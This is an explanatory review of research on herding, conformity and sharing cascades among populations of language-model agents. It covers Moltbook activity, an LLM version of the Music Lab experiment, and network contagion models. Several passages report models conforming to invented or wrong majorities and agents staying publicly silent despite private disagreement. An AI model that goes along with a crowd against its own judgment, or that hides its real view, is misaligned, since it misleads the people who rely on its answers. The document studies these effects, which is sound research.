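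The dates of the closure are also inconsistent. Li says it lasted 44 hours but dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours. A start on 1 February would make it 44 hours, but Lewis quotes posts from 2 February, and several of the datasets that Feng and colleagues combined include that day. Li also counts 101 comments on 2 February, from just four accounts. The site must have been open for at least part of the supposed closure.

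The drops in the table are no better evidence of human effort. Every topic lost share, including "my human", which Li doesn't attribute to prompting by owners. In the paper's first version, which used data up to 5 February, the share of secret-language posts hardly changed and that of "my human" fell 2.5-fold. Five more days of data made both drops about 1.6 times as large. A flood of unrelated posts, like the token-minting posts of 9 February, would reduce both shares by the same factor.

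An author's note in Li's paper warns that errors may remain because the work was rushed and relied heavily on AI tools. Li also acknowledges that there is no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, and one would be difficult to build from public data alone. Price and colleagues concluded that public data can't be used to determine how much of the activity was prompted and how much was autonomous, and they made no claims about who was behind the posts.

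### Many accounts, few people

The evidence for human control is much stronger for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. Together they wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 per cent of the comments in Li's first dataset. Almost all of their comments with a usable date came from 5 February. EnronEnjoyer alone wrote 46,074, about one every two seconds if it ran all day.

When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four. Short gaps are weak evidence on their own, because two unrelated scripts that watch the newest posts would also comment within seconds of each other. The shared burst on a single day is more convincing. However, the revised version reports that each account's comments were more varied than those of ordinary authors, which might mean that several people ran the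 accounts or just that the prompts varied.

The 32 per cent figure covers only the comments Li collected. The revised version gives a total of 3.86 million comments on Moltbook by 10 February, of which Li had collected about 12 per cent. The four accounts' 131,399 comments are 3.4 per cent of that total. They may have written others that Li missed, but they probably didn't dominate the whole site. After 5 February they nearly stopped commenting, and their share of the comments Li collected dropped to 0.5 per cent.

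This coordination came from scripts posting on somebody's orders, so it doesn't show that agents began to act together after reading each other's posts. Someone counting comments could still mistake it for a sudden wave of interest, and a feed that ranks posts by comments could rank these as if it were one.

The security company Wiz, cited by Li, found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. One owner could register hundreds. The news site 404 Media reported that the exposed database also let people post as any agent. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) warns against strong claims about emergent behaviour because Moltbook didn't restrict human participation.

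The average of 88 agents per owner overstates how concentrated posting was, because most registered agents never posted. Li identified 18,651 owner accounts on X for a dataset with 22,020 authors in its first version and 55,932 in its revised one, which suggests between one and three active agents per owner. But some owners ran far more. About 31 per cent of the authors in the first version belonged to groups with nearly identical names, and the largest group had 167 members, so a topic that appears on a hundred accounts may reflect the wishes of one person.

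### How long a prompt's influence lasts

If people did start many topics, it matters whether agents then carried them further. Li's first version reports that human influence has a half-life of 0.65 reply levels, meaning that it halves with every 0.65 steps down a thread. After d levels, the share left would be

(1/2)^(d / 0.65)

This gives 34 per cent after one level and 12 per cent after two. If it were correct, a prompted topic would fade almost at once unless someone kept prompting it.

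However, Li mainly measured the length of messages. In threads started by an irregular author, length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two levels down. In threads started by a regular author, it fell from 113 to 22. The decline was nearly the same with and without supposed human influence, so the most likely explanation is that replies are shorter than posts. The length of a reply also doesn't indicate how closely it sticks to the subject.

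The revised version gives separate half-lives of 0.58 for irregular authors and 0.72 for regular ones. For the regular authors, the averages were 67, 68 and 38 words, which isn't a steady decay. The finding about which threads attract more comments also reversed. Threads by regular authors averaged more comments in the first version, 24.8 against 21.8, but far fewer in the second, 14.7 against 24.3. Neither version is a good basis for saying whether prompted posts spread better.

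A rare word can be easier to trace than a general theme. Lewis followed the word *isnād*, which refers to the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. An agent called AI-Noon, the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, explained the idea on Moltbook on 29 January. Another agent, eudaemon_0, soon adopted it and applied it to checking software for hidden dangers. By 8 February, other agents had used the word in 4,618 posts and comments. About 69 per cent of those posts and comments named neither agent, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon.

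Few agents would have come up with this word independently, so they most likely got it from each other's posts. Its spread is better evidence of imitation than posts about consciousness are. It also doesn't fit neatly into Li's two categories, because a household's religious traditions supplied the idea and agents that appear to have been running automatically passed it on. Eudaemon_0 was building a security tool for its owner, which may be why it kept returning to the subject. It also wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, so a good part of the spread may have come from that one account.

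### A loop through people

Replies between agents on Moltbook usually stopped after one step, but posts could also lead to more posts through people. In this loop, an owner asks an agent for something striking, someone shares a screenshot on X, journalists write about it, and readers set up their own agents or ask their existing ones for something similar. A person had to confirm each new account, so even agents that later ran without prompting could join the site only through this kind of loop.

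Agents on Moltbook published about 400 posts on 29 January, just before the site became widely known, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, and nearly 43,000 on 31 January, according to Li. A rush of new owners, unlike timers on existing agents, can explain this hundredfold increase in two days.

Holders of a cryptocurrency token called MOLT also had a financial reason to want more posts about conscious machines. The token launched alongside the site and gained more than 1,800 per cent within 24 hours, helped by the investor Marc Andreessen following Moltbook's account. Li found that promotional posts rose from 13 per cent of the total in the first two days to 21 per cent on 31 January and 28 per cent after the restart. The rise suggests that the attention drew in people with something to sell, though it doesn't prove that token holders wrote the posts.

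Fake posts can feed the loop too, because a screenshot of one can inspire an owner to request a real post like it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, checked several of the most widely shared screenshots. According to Li, Stewart traced some to people's marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

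Nobody has measured the gain of this loop, which would require knowing how many owners acted because of something they saw in the news. *Mind Viruses* suggests that some of Crustafarianism's spread came through owners who became interested in its website, but doesn't estimate how much. Such a loop takes hours or days to go round, while a loop between agents takes seconds. It also depends on people staying interested, which may help explain why most agents later fell silent, although their timers could have kept them posting without any press coverage.

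## Popularity counts: a Music Lab experiment with language models

Researchers could not tell whether a ranking loop caused the heavy concentration of upvotes on Moltbook, because nobody could rerun the site's first weeks with the vote counts hidden. In an experiment, researchers can hide the counts. They can also run the experiment several times from the same starting point to see whether the popular items were bound to win or just had a lucky start. A team at Columbia University did this with people and pop songs twenty years ago, and Hashemi's team has now repeated the study with language models.

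### The original experiment

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the eight influence worlds, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world and accumulated separately.

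The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each influence world and 1,400 in each independent world. In the grid version, the songs appeared in a random order for each visitor, so popularity was shown only by a number beside each title. In the ranked version, the influence worlds listed the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top.

In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent world. Success was also harder to predict, because a song's share of downloads differed more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent world. Both effects were stronger in the ranked version. Songs that did best in the independent world rarely failed in the influence worlds, and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible.

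### The same design with 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues kept this structure but generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that no model could have learned about the songs or their popularity in training. The agents received the songs' titles and lyrics but no audio.

Each agent acts once. Its prompt gives it an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It sees all 48 titles and must pick four. Then it reads the lyrics of those four songs and answers yes or no on whether it would recommend each one to others. Every yes raises that song's count by one before the next agent starts.

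In the independent condition, agents see the titles in random order without counts. Under weak influence, they see the counts, but the order is still random. Under strong influence, the most recommended songs come first, and the prompt tells the agents so. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, and eight worlds of 720 agents for each kind of influence:

1,440 + (8 × 720) + (8 × 720) = 12,960 agents

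With 13 models, this makes 168,480 agents. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, answered directly. The agents never exchanged messages or made a second visit, so reply loops and memory loops could not have affected the results.

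### How to measure herding and luck

All the measures start from a song's market share, its fraction of the recommendations in its world:

market share p(i) = recommendations for song i ÷ all recommendations in that world

To measure how far an influence world departs from the independent baseline, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

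D = sum over all songs of p(i) × ln[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is the song's share in the influence world and q(i) its share in the independent world. If the shares are identical, D is zero. Suppose there are only two songs, and agents choosing alone split evenly between them. If one song gets 80 per cent in an influence world, D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song that nobody recommended in the independent world could otherwise make D infinite.

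A high divergence doesn't prove that luck decided the winners. If counts made every world exaggerate the same favourites, D would be high but anyone could predict the chart. The researchers therefore also measured unpredictability, as Salganik's team had done:

u(i) = average of |p(i) in one world − p(i) in another|, over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds

U = average of u(i) over the 48 songs

For the baseline, they split the independent world into random halves of 720 agents and compared the two halves, repeating this 1,000 times. Values of U are small because the average song's share is 1/48, or about 0.021. Multiplying U by 24 gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to turn one world's chart into another's.

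### What the counts did

Displaying counts changed the outcome for every model. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio was lower under strong influence because people reacted more to the ranked list than the models did. Sorting by popularity raised the models' average divergence by 65 per cent, which, given the two ratios, implies that the human figure rose almost fourfold.

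Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, the non-reasoning models' average divergence was 1.62. If agents on their own liked all 48 songs equally, this would be equivalent to giving all their recommendations to nine or ten songs. The reasoning models' average works out to about 0.5, equivalent to spreading recommendations over 29 songs. GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the Gemma models, diverged more than eight times as far as humans.

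The winners also depended heavily on luck. Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 under strong influence and 0.0028 in the independent condition. About 57 per cent of the recommendations would therefore have to move to make two influence worlds match, compared with 7 per cent for two groups of agents choosing alone. All 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence.

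The first 30 agents in each world had a lasting effect, although they made up only 4 per cent of its population. The table shows how strongly two predictors correlated with a song's market share under strong influence (1 would be a perfect match). The independent column covers the whole run, and the other column compares the first 30 agents with all later agents.

| Population | Independent choices | First 30 agents or people |
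|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Average, reasoning models | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Average, non-reasoning models | 0.34 | 0.93 |

With Gemma 3 4B, later agents reproduced the early chart almost perfectly, even though that chart had little to do with what the model preferred on its own. Under weak influence, the first 30 agents' choices still predicted later choices better than independent preferences did for 12 of the 13 models. For people, early choices were a much worse predictor than independent preferences, at 0.32 against 0.74. Part of this difference between models and people is probably noise, because 30 visitors to the grid version made only about 35 downloads in total, too few to rank 48 songs reliably, while 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

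Two changes to the set-up left the main pattern intact. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased the average divergence of the non-reasoning models. Letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75. Some of that fall is arithmetic, since even agents that all picked the same songs would then spread their recommendations over 12 songs.

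### How a small lead grows

A toy rule shows why stronger influence can change the outcome so much. Suppose that each new agent chooses one item, with a chance proportional to the item's count n raised to a power a:

chance of choosing item i = n(i)^a ÷ sum of n^a over all items

If two items have counts of 10 and 8, the leader has 56 per cent of the choices so far. If a = 2, its chance of getting the next one is 100 / (100 + 64) = 61 per cent, which is more than its current share, so its share tends to grow. If a = 1, the chance is 56 per cent and the share stays the same on average. If a = 0.5, the chance is 53 per cent and the share tends to fall towards one half.

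Mathematicians call this process a generalized Pólya urn. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, set out what happens in the long run if the items are equally attractive:

- With a below one, all items end up with equal shares, whatever the early choices were.
- With a equal to one, the shares settle at values that depend on luck. If two items start with a count of one each, every final split is equally likely.
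- With a above one, a single item eventually receives every new choice, and chance decides which.

A winner can emerge very early. With a = 2 and two items that start at one each, the item chosen first has a 54 per cent probability of getting every later choice.

Real items differ in appeal, and the rule can account for this by multiplying each item's weight by its own fixed number. With a = 0.5, an item that is 1.5 times as appealing as its rival ends up with 1.5² = 2.25 times as many choices. The counts amplify its advantage, but the better item still finishes ahead every time, so divergence is high and unpredictability is low. When a is above one, the better item can fall behind permanently. The unpredictable charts of models like Gemma 3 4B look more like this case, although Hashemi and colleagues did not estimate a. Their agents also had to pick four different songs, which makes it hard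 for one song to get all the choices.

### Whether cascades correct themselves

A cascade corrects itself if later choices move back towards what agents would choose independently. According to van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), a population gets stuck on a worse option only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it.

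Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95 per cent of the early choosers do. If later people settle halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose A. If this second wave is as large as the first, A's overall share drops to 75 per cent. The next wave then chooses A only 45 per cent of the time, and A's share keeps falling because the crowd's influence, though strong, is too weak to sustain the early mistake.

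Van de Rijt found this pattern in the Music Lab data. He split the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking in the independent world. The later half matched the independent ranking more closely in 15 of the 16 worlds. On average, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid version and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked version.

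People even recovered from false information. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) inverted the chart partway through the experiment, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest count. Most songs then gained or lost real popularity to match their false counts. But van de Rijt's reanalysis shows that the previous favourite recovered in both inverted worlds. Among the second half of participants, it beat the song that had taken its place by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

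Hashemi and colleagues applied the same split to the agents and found no consistent improvement, with the match rising in some worlds and falling in others. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. The lack of improvement is a problem mainly for the populations that had strayed far from their independent choices, since GPT-5 agents had little to correct.

The comparison may also be unfair to the models. Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors to Music Lab missed the best songs because they sampled only a few of the 48, and that later visitors used the counts to find them. If so, some of the human correction came from using the counts rather than from resisting them. Correction can also take longer than 720 choices. In another experiment, van de Rijt had people make longer sequences of choices between two options, and the better option eventually won in every trial. Nobody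 has run the agents long enough to see whether the better option would also win among them.

### From songs to posts

The evidence that popularity counts change what agents choose is strong, because each model is compared with its own baseline. The comparison with people is much looser, because people heard music and decided whether to download a song for themselves, while agents read lyrics and decided whether to recommend it to others. According to Salganik and colleagues, the median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, whereas every agent had to examine four songs and could not stop early.

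People also picked songs near the top of the list far more often, even when the order was random, while most models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions. Some of the human herding in the ranked version therefore came from people not reading to the end of the list. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that their results probably understate how much more the models respond to popularity itself than people do. The size of the social influence effect also varies across other experiments with people. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes one in which ranking affected unpredictability more than social influence did, and another that found no effect of social influence.

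The agents may have had sensible reasons to follow the counts, since a title reveals little about a song and a high count suggests that others read the lyrics and liked them. But the prompt included only the number of recommendations for each song, not who made them. The recommendations came from copies of the same model with different personas, so an agent that assumed a varied crowd of listeners would give the counts too much weight. Because each population ran on a single model, the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would dampen the effect. Different models might favour different songs and cancel out one another's early leads, or they might all follow whichever song got ahead first.

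The experiment also kept all 48 songs available throughout, whereas most public feeds favour recent posts, so an early leader soon has to compete with newer ones. This should limit how long one post can dominate, though a topic could last longer if agents keep writing new posts about it. Every agent in the experiment also saw the same totals for its whole world. Many feeds instead show what followed accounts have shared, and *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that responses measured in one large group give wrong predictions in that setting.

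### What to expect from newer models

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's results with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation between score and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own baseline, was about −0.7 under both.

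The 13 models scored from 1 (Gemma 3 4B) to 48 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On the same version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives those two newer models 66 and 61. If the trend continued, they would herd less than most of the models in the experiment, and perhaps less than people. But this forecast is weakly supported, because it extends a line fitted to only 13 models far beyond their highest score.

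It is also unclear whether capability or reasoning explains the difference, since most of the high scorers were reasoning models. Comparisons between the few models with similar scores give conflicting results. Under strong influence, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, stayed much closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, which doesn't (correlations of 0.63 and 0.32). But Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning stayed closer than GPT-5 nano with reasoning (0.67 and 0.39). A better test would run the same model with reasoning on and off. One candidate is GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 42 with reasoning off.

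The trend may also depend on the task. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) exposed 23 models to groups that unanimously gave a wrong answer. More accurate models conformed less on two of the three tests, but larger models did not, and conformity was highest where a model could not check the answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also found that each model conforms most on the tasks that are hardest for it. A more capable model can be more certain about a chemistry question, but the question of which song or post to recommend has no correct answer.

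Newer models still follow a crowd when several answers seem reasonable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six of them, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill in a missing word. The researchers then invented ten other participants who all preferred a word that the model sometimes used but that was not its favourite. The model's use of that word rose by 49 percentage points on average, from 33 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the ten participants chose a word with a very different meaning, the models almost ignored them. The experiment tested the influence of an invented majority and had no feedback loop, but a loop among plausible posts could build on the same tendency.

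Conversation may further weaken the link with capability. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had groups of 20 agents discuss a social norm that 16 of them were told to oppose privately. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of those opponents did not object publicly, and more capable models were no more outspoken. The prompts encouraged silence by telling the opponents that they wanted to fit in, but the range was still 52 to 92 per cent without both that instruction and the claim that most others supported the norm.

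## Sharing cascades: predicting when a post spreads among agents

In a feed of posts from followed accounts, a post has to pass from one agent to the next, unlike the shared totals in the song experiment. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Fabian Baumann and Michele Starnini simulated this kind of spread and found that tests of a single agent could predict how far a post would get, but only if the tests took into account how many accounts the agent followed.

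### A thousand agents and four posts

Each simulation has 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. Linked agents follow each other. At the start, a random fraction of the agents, called seeds, share a post. Each agent that follows at least one sharer then reads the post and the number of accounts it follows that support the post, and answers yes or no to resharing it. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user "that tries to maximize engagement".

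All the agents in a round decide at the same time. New sharers raise the counts that their contacts see, and those contacts decide in the next round. An agent that declined decides again each time its count goes up, but no agent can undo a share. The cascade ends when a round produces no new sharers.

The posts are "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". Baumann and Starnini tried them on three types of network. Two are random networks, in which any two agents are equally likely to be linked. Agents have an average of two contacts in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent links to three existing ones, usually those that already have many links. This gives most agents three to five contacts and creates a few hubs, the largest with 155. The runs with live agents included 100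 cascades at each setting, with seeds making up 2 to 26 per cent of the population.

### Why 2 out of 10 differs from 20 out of 100

The researchers describe an agent's behaviour by its response:

f(m, k) = probability that an agent shares when m of the k accounts it follows have shared

They measured it by asking the model the same question 200 times for each combination of m and k, which took about two million queries per post.

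Agents with more contacts need a larger number of them to share a post before they are likely to share it too, but a smaller proportion. For agents with 20 contacts, sharing became more likely than not once about 30 per cent of them had shared, or roughly six accounts. For agents with 152 contacts, the threshold was about 10 per cent, or roughly 15 accounts. Even when the proportion was the same, the probability of sharing varied with the number of contacts. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared with a probability of at most 0.01, while an agent with 20 sharers among 100 contacts shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. These results differ from older theories of how behaviour spreads, which usually assume that people respond either to the number of their contacts who have acted or to the proportion.

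Baumann and Starnini see this as agreeing with *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which found that models follow a majority less strongly in larger groups. The agreement is loose, because *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the earlier result to the difficulty of spotting a slim majority in a long list of opinions. A prompt that states the count removes that difficulty. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that for three other models, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500. The effect of group size seems to depend on the model and on how the prompt presents the group.

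The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the gun-rights post had a response of 0.82, while the other three posts had at most 0.23. At 20 contacts, all four posts needed a similar proportion of sharers, between 28 and 34 per cent. Researchers call a behaviour a simple contagion if it can spread from a single contact and a complex contagion if it needs reinforcement from several (*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, 2026). The gun-rights post was close to a simple contagion among agents with few contacts and a complex one among the rest.

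### Watts' condition as a loop gain

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) derives the conditions under which a few initial sharers can set off a cascade across a whole network. In a large, sparse network, a few scattered sharers rarely have a contact in common, so at first almost no agent sees more than one of them. The post can spread only through agents that will share it after seeing a single contact do so, which Watts calls "vulnerable". A network-wide cascade requires the vulnerable agents to form a connected cluster that reaches across the network.

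Watts gave each agent a fixed threshold, but the condition also works with probabilities, and then it is a loop gain:

gain = sum over all k of q(k) × (k − 1) × f(1, k)

Here q(k) is the chance that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. That agent shares the post with probability f(1, k). If it does, it exposes k − 1 further contacts, since the other contact is the agent it got the post from. If the gain is below one, a post that starts with very few agents dies out.

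On the random network with an average of two contacts, the agent at the end of a link has three contacts on average, because well-connected agents are at the end of more links. One of the three is the agent the post came from, which leaves two who could receive it next. If every agent responded to a single sharer with probability 0.23, the gain would be 2 × 0.23 = 0.46, and sharing that started from a small seed would die out.

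However, the measured responses are not flat. The table shows how agents with two and three contacts respond to a single sharer. The last three columns give the tipping seed, which is the smallest percentage of seeds at which the researchers calculate that the post reaches half of all agents.

| Post | f(1, 2) | f(1, 3) | Random, 2 contacts | Random, 5 contacts | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
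| Migration must be limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

On the sparsest network, the gain was 0.79 for the gun-rights post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. A link there leads to an agent with two contacts 27 per cent of the time, and to one with three contacts equally often. For the gun-rights post, these two groups supply most of the gain:

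- two contacts: 0.27 × 1 × 1.00 = 0.27
- three contacts: 0.27 × 2 × 0.82 = 0.44

Agents with four or more contacts must account for the remaining 0.08. They would add about 1.19 if one sharer were always enough to convince them, so they can have responded only about 6 per cent of the time on average. The post therefore depended almost entirely on agents with fewer than four contacts.

A gain of 0.79 is still below one, so a handful of seeds would not be enough. But the gain rises as the post spreads, because some agents begin to see two or three sharers, and those that ignored the first may respond to the second. Starting from 0.79, it doesn't have to rise far to pass one. The calculated tipping point is a seed of about 1.6 per cent, or 16 agents, from which the post reaches about 73 per cent. That is nearly everyone it could reach, since about a fifth of the agents in such a network have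 no chain of links to the main cluster. The other three posts had no tipping point on this network, and their final reach grew smoothly with the size of the seed.

The 1.6 per cent figure comes from the theory and from simulations that replaced the model with random draws. The runs with live agents started at 2 per cent, and the average cascade passed the halfway mark at about 3 per cent, still far below what the other posts needed.

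The gun-rights post also tipped more easily on the sparse network than on the denser ones, even though more links give a post more routes. This can happen because, as Watts explained, extra links expose more agents to a post but also make each sharer a smaller part of what an agent sees. Cascades can therefore fail in a network with too many links as well as in one with too few. Showing agents more accounts on a platform could speed up a post's spread or slow it down.

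### From one agent to the whole network

To predict a full cascade, Baumann and Starnini first had to allow for repeated chances. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has considered the post at one sharer, at two, and so on up to m. The probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the responses to the first three sharers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, this comes to 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.81, which is higher than any single response.

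The researchers next calculate the chance that a link leads to a sharer, starting with the seed fraction as an estimate. They calculate how likely agents are to share if each contact has shared with that probability, which gives a higher estimate, and repeat the process until the estimate stops rising. For most seed fractions, a slightly larger seed raises this stopping point slightly. At the tipping point, the low stopping point disappears, and the estimate keeps rising until it corresponds to a much larger cascade.

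The predictions closely matched the runs with live agents on all three networks. The researchers say this was to be expected, since each agent was given only the post, m and k, all of which the tests had covered. The police post and, to a lesser extent, "Migration must be limited" spread slightly earlier than predicted. Small errors in the measured response could be the cause, because their effect grows near a tipping point.

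The prediction failed badly when it left out the number of contacts each agent had. The researchers averaged the response over every number of contacts that occurred in a network and gave all agents the result. In the network with hubs, only 11 per cent of agents had ten or more contacts, but they carried 94 per cent of the weight in this average. For "Migration must be limited", the averaged agent became more likely than not to share the post once 20 per cent of its contacts had shared it, whereas real agents with three to five contacts needed 37 to 46 per cent. The averaged response therefore predicted network-wide cascades from seeds of 1 per cent or less, but the four posts needed 4 to 13 per cent.

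For the gun-rights post on the sparsest network, the error went in the opposite direction, so no single correction factor could fix both errors. The average put the response to one sharer in three at 0.45 instead of 0.82 and failed to predict the cascade.

Over all posts and networks, a plain average missed the final reach by a mean of 14 percentage points. The error fell to 9 points when the researchers weighted each response by the number of agents it applies to, and to about 8 when they weighted it by how often links lead to such agents. Using the response of the best-connected agents for everyone was worse. Every post took over every network from a seed of 0.5 per cent when the researchers applied that response by proportion, and the posts hardly spread when they applied it by count.

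Doing the same for a live platform would be hard because the number of tests grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has, and outsiders rarely know who follows whom. The platform's owner has that information, but would still need to know which models and prompts its agents use.

### Who shares first

Baumann and Starnini chose their seeds at random, but anyone trying to push a post would probably start with hubs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured the advantage of using hubs in a different game. Pairs of linked agents each choose one of two words, trying to match, based on their last five encounters. Once everyone has settled on one word, the researchers add agents that always say the other. In a network of 10,000 agents with large hubs, these stubborn agents had to make up 16 per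 cent of the population to overturn the convention if placed at random, 3 per cent if placed at the hubs, and 35 per cent if placed among the least connected agents.

Passaro and colleagues used choice probabilities that earlier researchers had measured in four models, including GPT-4o, and assumed that these don't depend on how many contacts an agent has. Baumann and Starnini's results make that assumption risky in general, but it is more plausible here because each agent meets one partner at a time and never sees a count. The percentages describe overturning a settled convention, so they don't apply directly to the spread of a new post.

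### Other models, memories and arguments

The cascade study used one small model, and other models may respond very differently. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had seven open models classify short texts, then showed each one the answer and explanation of a peer that disagreed. On sarcastic remarks, the average shift towards the peer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.28 for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma shifted this much even though it had given the same answer every time on 99.95 per cent of the texts when working alone. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that larger models conform less to a unanimous wrong majority, but it used questions with a correct answer. In practice, f(m, k) would have to be measured separately for each model.

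The prompt's instruction to seek engagement may also have strengthened the effect, because it gave agents a reason to treat a high count as a sign that a post would do well. The researchers did not test a version without that instruction. If an agent gave five replies in a row that took no position, a coin toss decided whether it shared the post. A model that always refused to take sides on guns or migration would therefore share posts on those topics about half the time.

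The cascades also don't show how often agents would share a post without a contact's influence, because agents never see the post unless a contact has shared it. The Mistral agents may have shared the gun-rights post so readily because they were influenced by a single sharer, or because they would have shared that sentence anyway. The researchers did not test other wordings.

An opinion study from June 2026 suggests that such built-in preferences can be strong. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. Each group ran on a small Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. Every agent started with an assigned stance. Before each post, it read up to ten posts by its contacts and its own recent reasoning, so unlike Mistral in the sharing study, it had arguments to consider and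 a memory. The researchers scored the opinion in each post automatically and fitted this rule:

next opinion = a × own current opinion + b × average opinion of contacts + c × starting opinion + d × default opinion

The four weights add up to one. The default is an opinion that all agents of a given model share on a given topic. Its weight, d, was between 0.17 and 0.37, and including the default cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. The contacts' weight varied much more. On gun control, it was 0.004 for Llama, about a seventieth of the default's weight, but 0.165 for Gemma, nearly equal to the default's.

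Under this rule, averaging with contacts brings agents closer together but barely moves the group, while the default pulls everyone in the same direction. A group of agents could therefore drift to one opinion and look coordinated, even if they hardly influenced one another. The size of the default's pull is uncertain, though. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that it may include effects of the prompt and the scoring, which agreed only moderately with human ratings.

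The two studies' findings on how much agents influence one another are compatible because their setups differed. Mistral had little information besides a count and could never withdraw a share, so its cascades could only grow. Probine's agents could change their opinions at every step, so they had repeated chances to return to the default opinion. On a real platform, a repost is closer to the first setup, and a long discussion is closer to the second.

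Groups of agents can remain predictable even when their members talk to each other. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents with different personas, who exchanged short arguments over eight rounds. A rule in which each agent tends to yield to social pressure predicted how opinions changed on new questions and in new types of network. But the researchers fitted the rule to records of whole groups rather than to tests of single agents, and each agent saw only the latest messages. With a longer memory, an agent that has twice declined to share a post may be more reluctant the third time, or may find the post familiar by then. The formula for repeated chances assumes that neither happens.

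## Reposts, follows and engagement rewards on simulated platforms

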